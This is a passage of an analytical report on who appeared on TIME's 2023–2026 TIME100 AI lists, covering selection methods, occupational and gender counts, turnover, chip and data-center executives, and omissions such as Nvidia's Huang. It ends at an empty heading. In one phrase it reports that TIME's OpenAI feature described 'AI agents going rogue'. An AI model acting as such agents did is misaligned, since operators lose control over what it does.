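# Who made the TIME100 AI 2026 list, compared with the 2023, 2024 and 2025 lists

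## How TIME compiles the list, and how the four editions compare in numbers

The TIME100 AI is an annual list of the 100 people whom the American magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence. The first edition came out on September 7, 2023, and the fourth on August 27, 2026. The list is separate from the TIME100, the magazine's general list of influential people, and TIME does not rank the honorees. Most have their own profile, but two or three people sometimes share one, as OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Mark Chen do in 2026.

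A place on the list shows only that a group of editors judged someone influential, and that judgment depends on what they were looking for. TIME started the list in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its editor in chief, Sam Jacobs, has explained the list's purpose in a letter with each edition. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, called the first group "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led that first selection, told him that the team wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and innovators trying to use AI on social problems. TIME was therefore not simply choosing the hundred most powerful people in the field, and it deliberately left room for some people with very little power.

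### How TIME chooses the names

The procedure has changed little. In 2023, editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut hundreds of nominations to 100. Jacobs wrote that they interviewed nearly everyone on the list. In 2024, the editors, led by Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed, also consulted people from the first list (TIME, 2024). For the 2025 list, staff again spent months on research and asked industry leaders and dozens of experts for names, according to the press release (TIME, 2025). Javed was lead editor in 2025 and 2026. The State of AI (2026), a commentary on the newest list, describes the same process of several months' work and solicited recommendations, with 17 reporters writing the profiles.

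None of these accounts mentions a score, a set of weighted criteria or a threshold. Nobody outside the magazine can reproduce the selection or find out whether someone left off the list was narrowly rejected or never considered.

The State of AI objects that a process which begins by asking prominent people for names partly measures whom the field would like to see recognized. It also objects that the process lags, because people become visible well after they do the work that matters. Both points seem right, and the first applies most to 2024, when earlier honorees helped pick the next ones. But recommendations are only one input, and the editors have clearly looked beyond the industry's own favorites. The 2024 list included the chairperson of the Content Moderators Union, the head of that union's Nigeria chapter, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old campaigner against deepfakes. It seems unlikely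 that many AI executives recommended them.

### The four headings

TIME groups honorees as Leaders, Innovators, Shapers or Thinkers. The 2026 list has 26 Leaders, 25 Innovators, and 49 Shapers and Thinkers combined. TIME's lists don't define these headings, but *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, describes the Innovators as people developing new applications and approaches, and its examples of Leaders are mostly company heads.

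TIME applies its category labels loosely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was a Leader in 2023, a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader again in 2025 and 2026, though his job did not change. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, was a Shaper in 2024 and a Leader in 2025. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, appeared as an Innovator. The 2026 list has the head of the chip company Broadcom as a Leader and the head of the memory-chip company Micron as an Innovator.

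The number of executives on the whole list barely changed between 2023 and 2024, even though the Leaders category shrank from 25 people to 15 and the Shapers grew from 27 to 37. TIME listed several executives under Shapers in 2024, including Amodei, Huffman and the investor Vinod Khosla.

### Counting people by occupation

Comparing the editions over time therefore requires grouping people by job. This report counts people rather than profiles, and assigns each person to one group based on the job TIME prints beside their name. Counting profiles would count OpenAI's three executives in 2026 as one.

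Staff of government bodies that test AI systems count as safety and evaluation specialists rather than officials, because their work is testing. One example is Arvind Raman, acting head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

Many people fit two groups. A company's vice president of research is both an executive and a researcher, and the head of a nonprofit that builds software is partly a founder and partly a campaigner. Each such person counts toward the upper end of both groups' ranges but not the lower end, which makes the ranges wide.

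Ilya Sutskever is hard to assign to a single role. In 2023 TIME listed him as "Co-Founder and Chief Scientist, OpenAI", so he could count as an executive or a researcher. By 2024 he was co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, so he could count as an executive or a safety specialist. His expertise had not changed, and TIME called him a Thinker both times. Choosing one role for either year would mean guessing how he spends his working day, so including him widens the ranges for both years.

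The same rule can move a person between groups even when the right group is clear in each edition. TIME listed Stuart Russell as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, so he counts as a researcher in that edition. In 2025 it listed him as co-founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which puts him with the safety specialists. Some of the movement between editions therefore reflects a change in the role TIME printed more than a change in the person.

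Together, the sources give complete rosters for the first two editions. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, reprinted the 2023 names and jobs but omitted Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who appears in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023). The 2024 roster from TIME is missing only Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, who appears in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024).

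The two later rosters have gaps, and all of the gaps are among the Shapers and Thinkers.

For 2025, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) gives all the Leaders and Innovators and three Shapers, 51 people in total. The editor's letter from TIME (2025) adds five more:

- David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser
- Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission
- the French minister Clara Chappaz
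- Pope Leo XIV
- the researcher Yoshua Bengio

The press release names Joanne Jang of OpenAI. MIT RAISE (2025), an education initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, names its director, Cynthia Breazeal, and a colleague, Regina Barzilay. That makes 59 people, with 41 names missing.

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) names 55 people: every Leader and Innovator, and four Shapers. TIME's profiles *Bernie Sanders* (2026) and *Mira Murati* (2026) add the US senator and the former OpenAI technology chief. The State of AI mentions four others, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the entertainer Paris Hilton, the union leader Liz Shuler and Alessandra Sala of the image library Shutterstock. *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* by Вильтовский (2026), a report on the Russian site Lifehacker, adds Sutskever, Anthropic's Jack Clark, the YouTuber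 Hank Green and the writer Andy Masley. The total is 65 of the 100 names, with 35 missing.

An asterisk in the table marks a figure that TIME published or that follows directly from a published figure. The other figures are this report's own counts from the rosters, except the combined figures for Shapers and Thinkers in 2025 and 2026, which are 100 minus the number of Leaders and Innovators. Where names are missing, the table gives no total for the edition, but the last two rows cover only the Leaders and Innovators, whose names are complete in all four years.

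| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People identified by name | 100 | 100 | 59 | 65 |
| Profiles (entries) | 97* | 99* | 100* | 95* |
| Leaders | 25 | 15 | 24 | 26 |
| Innovators | 23 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Shapers | 27 | 37 | 52 with Thinkers | 49 with Thinkers |
| Thinkers | 25 | 23 | see Shapers | see Shapers |
| Company executives, founders and investors | 36–48 (TIME: 43*) | 36–49 | no total | no total |
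| Researchers, in universities and companies | 19–28 | 11–20 | no total | no total |
| Safety and evaluation specialists | 6–9 | 7–12 | no total | no total |
| Politicians and officials | 5–6 | 12–14 | no total | no total |
| Labor leaders, campaigners and nonprofit heads | 7–15 | 10–15 | no total | no total |
| Artists, entertainers and media figures | 10–11 | 6–8 | no total | no total |
| Women and nonbinary people | 41* | 30 | no total | no total |
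| Repeat honorees | first edition | 9* | 16* | at least 12 |
| Executives among Leaders and Innovators | 34–37 of 48 | 29–31 of 40 | 39–43 of 48 | 42–47 of 51 |
| Women and nonbinary people among Leaders and Innovators | 17 of 48 | 8 of 40 | 11 of 48 | 11 of 51 |

TIME's figures offer a check on the method. According to Daily Tribune, the 2023 list had 43 corporate leaders and founders, within the method's range of 36 to 48. It also had 41 women and nonbinary people, which matches the count from the roster.

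The profile counts are a second check. TIME's data for 2026 contain 95 profiles. The known shared profiles (the OpenAI trio and three pairs) add five people, for a total of 100, so each of the 35 missing honorees has a separate profile. TIME's data for 2025 contain 100 profiles, but Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman of Meta share one, so either that edition had 101 people or the data are off by one. Counts for 2025 here assume 100 people, as TIME says.

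The clearest change between 2023 and 2024 was in the number of politicians and officials, which rose from five or six to at least twelve. The number of researchers probably fell, though the ranges for the two years overlap slightly, and the number of executives stayed the same.

After that, only the Leaders and Innovators allow a fair comparison. Executives made up roughly three quarters of the people under those two headings in 2023 and 2024, and more than four fifths in 2025 and 2026. The rise came in 2025, so it isn't peculiar to the 2026 list. It also doesn't prove that executives make up more of the whole list, because the missing names belong to the headings where TIME has put most of its campaigners, officials and academics.

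### Turnover and the "new additions"

Most honorees appear once. TIME reported that 91 of the 100 people on the 2024 list were not on the 2023 list, which matches the two rosters. The nine who returned were Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Huang, Sutskever, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman (who run AI work at Google and Microsoft, respectively), the safety researcher Jan Leike, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt.

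For 2025, TIME reported 16 repeat honorees. Thirteen of them are among the 59 known names:

- from the 2023 list only: Elon Musk, Wang, Russell and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li
- from the 2024 list only: Mark Zuckerberg, Friedman, Huffman, C.C. Wei of the chipmaker TSMC and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank
- from both: Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Huang

The other three would have to be among the 41 missing people. That is quite possible, so the evidence is consistent with the reported figure but does not fully confirm it.

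The 2026 edition has at least 12 repeat honorees, already more than in 2024. They are Altman, Brockman, Musk, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, LeCun, Sutskever, Murati, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Liang Rubo of ByteDance and Andrew Feldman of the chip company Cerebras. But the pool of former honorees has also grown, from 100 people before the 2024 edition to 191 before the 2025 edition and about 275 before the 2026 edition. In 2024, 9% of former honorees returned, and in 2025, 8% did. Most former honorees do not return in any given year, so a missing name is weak evidence that the person has lost influence.

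TIME's own wording also suggests that its editors look for new people. The 2024 edition described its list as "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders", and *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) repeats the phrase under its headline. The field was certainly changing fast, but the 91 newcomers in 2024 were not "an indication of just how quickly this field is changing", as TIME claimed, because a search for new additions would have produced high turnover even in a quiet year.

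TIME rotates people from the same company. It picked three different people from the software company Salesforce in three years: Clara Shih, then Silvio Savarese, then Adam Evans. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had one co-founder on the list in 2024 and the other in 2025. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was a Leader in 2025, and a Huawei director, He Tingbo, is one in 2026. The editors probably wanted to include Huawei again with someone new, rather than thinking Ren's influence had collapsed within a year.

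TIME does allow repeats, however, and Altman and Dario Amodei have been on all four lists. TIME usually drops people after one appearance, so Huang's absence from the 2026 list, which Вильтовский noted, is more telling than most because he was on each of the first three. In 2024 and 2025 the editors considered including him more important than novelty, but in 2026 they did not.

### Too many men and too few academics?

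One Bluesky user complained that the 2026 list has too many men and too few academics. A single post is not evidence of a wider reaction, but the rosters provide a partial check on both claims.

The claim about men holds up fairly well. Of the 65 people known from the 2026 list, 49 are men and 16 are women. To match the 41 women and nonbinary people on the 2023 list, 25 of the 35 missing names would have to be women or nonbinary people, which looks very unlikely. Matching the 30 on the 2024 list would take 14, which is possible because women have done better under Shapers and Thinkers, with 24 of 52 places in 2023 and 22 of 60 in 2024.

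Among Leaders and Innovators, the share of women and nonbinary people fell from 35% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and has changed little since, at 23% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of women rose from two to five among Leaders and fell from nine to six among Innovators.

Whether this is "too many" men depends on what the list is for. If it should show who holds power in AI, then the male majority among the Leaders mostly reflects who runs the companies, and the complaint should be directed at the industry. But TIME has defined the list more broadly, including ethicists and social innovators from the start, and in 2023 the editors chose 41 women and nonbinary people, so they had more freedom than that argument allows.

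The half about academics is harder to judge. In 2023, TIME listed ten honorees with a university post, or 13 counting those at research institutes such as Bengio's Mila in Montreal. In 2024 it listed three, or four with Bengio. These counts miss some academics whom TIME described by their other work. It listed Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago as the inventor of Nightshade, a tool that protects artists' images, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania as an author. Adding both would bring 2024 to six at most, still far fewer than in 2023, so the big drop in academics came two years before the complaint.

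Of the 65 people known so far for 2026, only Anima Anandkumar of Caltech is listed with a university post. The Leaders and Innovators have never included many academics, with one in 2023, none in 2024 and two in 2025. The State of AI describes the Leaders of 2023 as "mostly lab founders and academics", but none of those 25 had a university title. TIME has usually put its professors among the Thinkers, and the 35 missing names are all Thinkers or Shapers. Nine of them would have to be academics for the list to match 2023, and three for it to beat 2024, so it is too early to tell whether the complaint about academics is right.

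## Company executives: from AI laboratories to chips and data centers

Of the 26 people TIME listed as Leaders in 2026, 25 run or help run a company. The exception is Arvind Raman of CAISI. All 24 Leaders in 2025 came from companies, as did 24 of the 25 in 2023, counting investors. The exception in 2023 was Marc Raibert, who ran the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, a research institute that shares its name with a robot maker.

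Only 2024 is an exception, with 11 executives among 15 Leaders. The other four were Cari Tuna, president of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Zhuang Rongwen, head of China's internet regulator; Faisal Al Bannai, who led a government research council in Abu Dhabi; and Sasha Luccioni, who led work on AI and climate at Hugging Face but did not run the company.

Company executives made up nearly all of the Leaders from the start. Their share dipped in the one year when TIME chose fewer Leaders and put several executives under other headings. The bigger change is in the kinds of company the executives come from.

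### Who the 2026 executives are

On the broadest count, 47 of the 51 Leaders and Innovators of 2026 are company executives or founders. Sorting them by what their organizations mainly do in AI gives these numbers:

- **Model developers: 13 or 14.** They come from companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Moonshot AI.
- **Infrastructure executives: 9 or 10.** Their companies supply chips, memory, data centers or cloud computing, which is computing power that customers rent over the internet.
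- **Application makers: 14.** They put AI into a product for a particular use, such as legal work, medicine or music.
- **Others: 10.** These include A.G. Sulzberger of The New York Times, Nigel Vaz of the consultancy Publicis Sapient, and Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor finds human experts to help train models.

Eddie Wu accounts for both ranges, because Alibaba builds models and also sells cloud computing.

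TIME lists 11 of the 14 application makers as Innovators and seven of the nine executives who clearly work in infrastructure as Leaders. The other two infrastructure executives, Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron and Andrew Feldman of Cerebras, are Innovators. TIME seems to treat making a new product as innovation and controlling something other AI companies need as leadership, though it doesn't say so and doesn't do so consistently.

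### What the infrastructure executives control

TIME's stated aim partly explains why so many of them made the list. As Webull (2026) quotes it, TIME wants people who represent the year's main storylines and who it thinks have the most influence over them. TIME had pursued the data center storyline itself, and The State of AI points out that the editor's letter directs readers to the magazine's reporting on it, from Arctic Norway to Tennessee and Texas.

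Larry Ellison is on the list largely because he was willing to borrow. Oracle, the company he co-founded, was a smaller cloud provider than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. TIME's *Larry Ellison* (2026) credits him with setting it apart by taking on about $130 billion of debt to build data centers. Oracle is helping to build Stargate, a network of data centers for OpenAI that could cost up to $500 billion. Ellison appeared with President Trump and Sam Altman at the White House when they announced it in January 2025. He has more say over his company than most executives on the list, since he still owns roughly 40% of Oracle, according to Commercial Observer's *Larry Ellison* (2026). But Oracle would still owe its debt if OpenAI stopped growing, and TIME notes that Oracle's fortunes now depend closely on OpenAI's.

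Hock Tan's company, Broadcom, helps AI developers design their own chips, so that they depend less on Nvidia, the market leader. Broadcom's customers include four of the biggest American model developers. Booth's TIME profile *Hock Tan* (2026) traces the business back to Google's tensor processing units, which Google first deployed in 2015. Google now trains its Gemini models on the eighth generation and has extended the partnership to 2031. In April 2026, Anthropic signed a deal with Broadcom and Google for several gigawatts' worth of these chips, and Meta extended its partnership with Broadcom. In June, OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a processor it developed with Broadcom.

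Tan is also moving into finance. Broadcom is launching a platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone that is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, beginning with $35 billion for Anthropic's expansion. By comparison, the data centers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) owned in the United States at the end of 2025 had a capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. The 20 gigawatts are only planned so far, but if Tan finances even part of them, he will influence which AI companies can afford to grow, as well as which chips they use.

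That AWS figure comes from Commercial Observer's *Matt Garman* (2026), which cites ABI Research. AWS had the most data centers in the country, with 105, followed by Meta with 85. Garman has run AWS since June 2024. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* puts AWS's sales at roughly $150 billion a year and describes it as Anthropic's primary training partner. Of the infrastructure executives on the list, Garman is probably the easiest to justify on size alone. But AWS was already very large in 2023, when nobody from it was on the list.

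Michael Intrator and Josh Payne run much younger companies that specialize in renting computing power to AI developers. NJBIZ's *No. 5* (2026) reports that Intrator's CoreWeave raised $1.5 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in March 2025 and soon reached a value of about $50 billion. According to the R&D Council of New Jersey's *Science & Technology Medal*, an award page, nine of the ten leading model providers use CoreWeave's cloud. The page reads like company publicity, so the exact figure may not be reliable, but even half that number would mean CoreWeave supplies several companies that compete directly with each other.

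Payne, a 32-year-old former coal miner, founded Nscale on the idea that AI companies would always pay for computing power if someone built data centers where electricity was cheap. It is now building above the Arctic Circle, on the Portuguese coast and along the Ohio River. Perrigo's TIME profile *Josh Payne* (2026) explains that Nvidia helps cover some of the upfront costs and liabilities, and in return gets its chips into use faster and reaches a wider range of customers. Nscale is worth about $14.6 billion. Payne says its capacity for 2027 has nearly sold out. This is the best argument for his influence, because customers who need computing power soon have few places to go, but it relies on his own account of Nscale's orders.

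Mehrotra's company, Micron, makes memory chips, which hold the data that AI processors work on. In June 2026, it reported a 346% increase in sales. *Meet Micron, the under-the-radar chipmaker that just reported a 346% sales surge* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) credits the results with helping to stop a worldwide sell-off of AI shares. NewsX's *Who Is Sanjay Mehrotra* reports that Micron has passed $1 trillion in market value for the first time. Mehrotra has run Micron since 2017, so his place on the list mostly reflects the increased demand for memory, which is in short supply.

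Feldman's case is closer to the usual meaning of innovation. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, while other manufacturers cut each wafer into many small chips. It offers its processors as an alternative to Nvidia's. TIME also named Feldman in 2024, and he is the only one of these seven executives known to have been on an earlier list.

The remaining two are He Tingbo of Huawei and Liang Mong Song of SMIC, whose companies matter mainly because of China's effort to make its own chips.

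The profiles show how much these executives depend on other honorees. Oracle needs OpenAI, AWS trains Anthropic's models, and Broadcom sells to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia, whose chief executive TIME left out this year, partners with Nscale and CoreWeave and competes with Broadcom. These ties are hard to see in a list of individuals. It is hard to say whether Ellison or Altman has more influence over the other, and TIME can list both without deciding.

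### Did owners of physical assets replace the laboratory founders?

The State of AI argues that the Leaders have changed since 2023, when, by its account, they were mostly laboratory founders and academics. It calls the 2026 section "stacked with people who own physical objects" and names nine people as examples, the seven discussed above plus He and Liang. But two of them, Mehrotra and Feldman, are Innovators. The other seven make up a little over a quarter of the 26 Leaders.

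The description of 2023 is even less accurate. Only ten of the 25 people TIME called Leaders that year came from model developers. None had a university title, though some, including Andrew Ng, had taught at universities, so the word "academics" has some basis. The Leaders also included four investors (Marc Andreessen, Reid Hoffman, Daniel Gross and Kai-Fu Lee), Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, Clara Shih of Salesforce and Raquel Urtasun, who runs a self-driving truck company.

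The table sorts the Leaders of each edition by type of company. An executive whose company fits more than one type counts only toward the upper figure. In 2024 these executives were Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. In 2025 they were Andy Jassy of Amazon, Strive Masiyiwa of the African technology group Cassava and, among the Innovators, Tareq Amin of the Saudi company Humain. In 2026 the only one was Wu.

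| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Leaders | 25 | 15 | 24 | 26 |
| Company executives and investors | 24 | 11 | 24 | 25 |
| Model developers | 10 | 6–8 | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| Infrastructure executives | 2 | 2–4 | 5–7 | 7–8 |
| Investors | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Infrastructure executives among Innovators | 0 | 4 | 0–1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure executives under both headings | 2 of 48 | 6–8 of 40 | 5–8 of 48 | 9–10 of 51 |

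Infrastructure executives have gained ground since 2023, when the only two were Jensen Huang and Sandra Rivera, who ran Intel's data center and AI group. Model developers have still held around 40% of the Leaders' places throughout, but investors have disappeared from that category. The 2026 list includes two investors, Pat Grady and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, whom TIME calls Shapers.

The timing also doesn't fit a break in 2026, because the largest jump in chip executives came in 2024, counting Leaders and Innovators together. That year TIME listed Huang and C.C. Wei of the chip manufacturer TSMC as Leaders. Its Innovators included Lisa Su, Feldman, Jonathan Ross of the chip company Groq and Christophe Fouquet of ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In 2025 the Leaders included five chip executives: Huang and Wei again, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm and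 Rene Haas of Arm. Part of the apparent shift therefore comes from TIME listing chip executives as Leaders instead of Innovators.

Not all of these people control physical assets. Arm, the clearest exception, designs chips and licenses the designs. Campbell (2025), in *Rene Haas*, justified including Haas by Arm's reach, estimating that 70% of the world's population uses its technology. He also mentioned Malaysia's plan to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for blueprints for the country's own AI chips. Broadcom's business with the AI developers is also mostly design. Not all of them own their companies, either. Ellison owns a large part of Oracle, but Garman, who joined Amazon as an intern in 2005, runs AWS as an employee.

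The State of AI is right, though, that the 2026 list has something new. Four of the Leaders (Ellison, Garman, Intrator and Payne) mainly rent out computing power. No Leader in 2023 or 2024 had that as their main business, and in 2025 only Jassy and Masiyiwa came close. As well as people who design and make chips, TIME now names people who borrow money, find electricity and put up buildings. This change fits the year's news, but it doesn't show that data centers became more important to AI in 2026 than in 2023, because the models of 2023 needed them too.

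### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a shared profile among the 2026 Leaders. OpenAI's covers chief executive Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief research officer Mark Chen. Anthropic's covers siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who also shared a profile in 2023, when Altman and Brockman each had their own.

TIME's choices from the two companies have varied a lot. The 2025 and 2026 names may be incomplete because some Shapers and Thinkers are still unknown.

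| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Anna Makanju | Altman, Mira Murati | Altman, Fidji Simo, Joanne Jang | Altman, Brockman, Chen |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark | Dario Amodei, Leike, Amanda Askell, Chris Olah | Dario Amodei, Mike Krieger | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Clark |

The 2024 list was the low point for OpenAI, which had two people on it to Anthropic's four. The list included more people who had left OpenAI than people who still worked there. One of Anthropic's four was Leike, whom TIME had listed at OpenAI a year earlier. Sutskever had also left, and TIME identified Helen Toner as a former OpenAI board member and Daniel Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI governance researcher.

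The kinds of jobs on the list also changed. In 2023, OpenAI's five people included two researchers and its vice president of global affairs, Makanju. In 2025, TIME chose Altman, the head of OpenAI's consumer applications (Simo) and Jang, who led work on how its models behave. Anthropic's selections changed similarly, from three people concerned with research and safety alongside Dario Amodei in 2024 to its chief product officer, Krieger, in 2025. TIME's choices followed both companies' growth into large businesses with products to sell.

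TIME presented 2026 as a hard year for OpenAI. According to *The State of AI*, the magazine's feature on the company drew on dozens of interviews and described executives leaving, AI agents going rogue and a public backlash. Anthropic's strength in coding and in sales to businesses had lifted its valuation above OpenAI's, as both companies prepared for expected stock market listings. The feature also helps explain why Brockman is back on the list after two years away. He now runs large parts of OpenAI, including revenue and product marketing. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* described him as the public face of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026, soon after the list came out.

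The Express Tribune reports that Sam Jacobs, in his editor's letter, cited Dario Amodei's clash with the Pentagon as one sign of how "explosive and divisive" AI had become. Anthropic also appears in the infrastructure executives' stories, as a customer of Broadcom and AWS and as the first company that Tan's financing platform will support. Anthropic had a stronger year than OpenAI by most of the measures TIME mentions, but TIME named three Leaders from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

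Little can be concluded from that difference, because a shared profile lets TIME add a name without using another entry. The joint format makes more sense as a judgment about OpenAI. In 2024, Altman was the only person from the company under Leaders, and Murati, then its chief technology officer, was among the Innovators. In 2026, the editors apparently wanted to present OpenAI's leadership as a group of three.

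### Application founders among the Innovators

The executives under the Innovators heading are typically founders of companies that have brought AI into one line of work. Michael Truell's Cursor makes a program for writing software with AI. Daniel Nadler's OpenEvidence answers doctors' medical questions, and Winston Weinberg's Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers.

Harvey is the clearest example of what earns executives a place under the heading. The State of AI cites two facts from TIME's profile of Weinberg: Harvey's valuation passed $11 billion in March 2026, more than double its level the previous June, and more than 75 of the 100 highest-grossing American law firms were clients. These facts suggest commercial influence rather than technical achievement, because a cautious profession has started paying for the product, and the firms that haven't will feel pressure to follow. However, the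 number of clients doesn't show how much their lawyers use the product, and the valuation reflects what investors expect.

People can make the list without running a big business. Utkarsh Saxena's Adalat AI builds tools for India's courts, and Mohamed Moussa's Tarteel helps people memorize the Quran. Peter Steinberger is listed only as the creator of OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. Like Harvey, all three projects have a recognizable group of users. This makes Mehrotra an odd fit, since Micron's news was about selling far more of an existing kind of product.

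Medicine has been well represented since the first list. The 2023 Innovators included the founders of Curai and Woebot Health, and the 2024 Innovators included founders from Abridge, AEYE Health and Viz.ai. In 2026, Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health joins Nadler. Coding and law are newer, as none of the earlier Innovators ran a company devoted to either. Programmers were already using AI heavily by 2024, so TIME may have waited until one company stood out.

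In 2023, 12 of the 23 Innovators were company founders or executives, and nine were writers, musicians, artists or filmmakers, including Ted Chiang and Grimes. Founders and executives made up about 19 of 25 Innovators in 2024 and, by most counts, at least 20 of 25 in 2026. Nearly all the Leaders were already executives in 2023, so the growth in executives between then and 2026 came almost entirely from the Innovators, where founders took places that had once gone to artists.

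## Industry heads left out while celebrities were named: 2026 and 2024

The most visible complaint about the 2026 list was that TIME had picked celebrities over the people who run the industry, even though artists have lost many of their places to founders since 2023. Four days after the list came out, Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) objected that Huang of Nvidia and Su of AMD were missing while Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck were on it. Nvidia and AMD are the two main makers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use to train and run their models. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn't Make TIME's Top 100 People in AI List?* made a similar argument and added that the list also left out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis, who had recently left his job as head of Google DeepMind.

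The complaint makes two independent claims, that Huang deserved a place and that Hilton didn't. On a list of 100 people, there is no reason to think Hilton's place would otherwise have gone to Huang.

### Huang's absence and Su's

Huang has a much stronger case than the other. He was on all three earlier lists. Gizmodo reports that Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in its second fiscal quarter, more than double what it took in a year earlier, and that the Biden and Trump administrations both restricted exports of its chips to China. Nvidia is involved in so many of the circular deals that pay for AI infrastructure that people have started calling it the "central bank of AI".

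TIME had recently treated Huang as one of the most important people in the field. In December 2025 it named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year, a title it gives to whoever its editors think most shaped the past year's headlines. *Time names 'Architects of AI' as its 2025 Person of the Year* (Catalini, 2025) described a cover showing eight of them on a steel beam: Huang, Su, Zuckerberg, Hassabis, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Fei-Fei Li. Eight months later, Musk, Altman and Amodei were on the AI list, but Huang, Su, Zuckerberg and Hassabis were not. Li isn't among the 65 names known so far.

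The best point in the Tom's Hardware article is that the list includes the head of Micron, which supplies Nvidia's memory, and executives from some of Nvidia's cloud customers and competitors, but leaves out Huang, who runs Nvidia. The article goes too far in claiming that Nvidia's GPUs power the training of all frontier models, since Google trains Gemini on its own processors. Still, it is hard to see how Josh Payne of Nscale could have more influence over AI than Huang, whose company helps cover Nscale's upfront costs.

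Su's absence is less surprising, because she appears to have been on only one of the four lists, as an Innovator in 2024. She wasn't on the 2023 list, and in 2025 she was neither a Leader nor an Innovator. She could be one of that year's 41 unidentified Shapers and Thinkers, but TIME has usually listed the heads of chip companies as Leaders or Innovators, so she was almost certainly absent in 2025 too. "Snubbed" is therefore a misleading word for her omission in 2026. TIME had probably left her off the 2025 list only a few months before it named her an Architect of AI, so the two honors already differed.

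### Nvidia's only honoree

Nvidia's only representative in 2026 is Josh Parker, its head of sustainability, whom TIME lists as a Thinker. According to Axios' *Meet the sustainability exec at the center of the AI boom* (2026), Parker never planned to work at Nvidia or in sustainability. He joined in August 2023 and has to limit the company's environmental footprint while its business grows very quickly.

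TIME's *Josh Parker* (2026) describes how Parker started with a single colleague and now has a team four times as large. Part of the team's work is to persuade a skeptical public that AI can help the environment, for example by managing energy use or sorting recycling. The profile also covers Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of hardware and the first to rely entirely on liquid cooling, which the company says will greatly reduce the energy used for cooling. Nvidia is also testing ways for data centers to adjust their power use when grid demand is high.

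But according to the profile, Nvidia's Scope 3 emissions, the indirect emissions from its suppliers and from the use of its products, nearly tripled in two years. Nvidia has a target for cutting its emissions by 2030 but hasn't published the full climate footprint of its products in use, which shareholders have asked it to do. Parker concludes that the industry should communicate better about how sustainable AI is.

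TIME probably chose Parker because he works on data centers' energy and water use, which was among the year's big stories. The choice is hard to defend as a judgment about influence. Parker can improve how efficiently each data center runs, but Nvidia's total footprint depends mostly on how many chips it sells, and Huang has far more say over that.

### Musk and Johansson in 2024

Critics made a similar complaint in 2024, when Huang and Su were both on the list. TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* objected that TIME had left out Musk but included the actress Scarlett Johansson. It argued that Musk had the world's largest cluster of AI chips and data from Tesla's cars and the social network X. It blamed his absence on the magazine's dislike of his support for Donald Trump.

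TweakTown also complained that Altman and Zuckerberg were missing, but both were on the 2024 list. The article discusses the people on the cover, who included Huang, Su and the YouTuber Marques Brownlee, so TweakTown may have confused the cover with the full list.

Musk was left off the 2024 list, like most of the people named in 2023, because TIME was looking for new additions. Politics could still have played a part, since the editors made exceptions for Altman, Amodei and Huang and could have made one for him. But TIME named him again in 2025 as the founder of xAI and in 2026 as chief executive of SpaceX, and put him on the Architects cover in between, so any political objection the editors had didn't last long.

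Johansson's dispute with OpenAI helps explain her place on the list. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like her. She had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded Sky and that it hadn't meant to imitate Johansson, but it stopped using the voice.

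Johansson's dispute raised the question of whether an AI company may use a voice that resembles a person's without permission. She had no position in the industry, yet she got its best-known company to withdraw part of a product, which many executives on the list could not have done.

### What the celebrities of 2026 did

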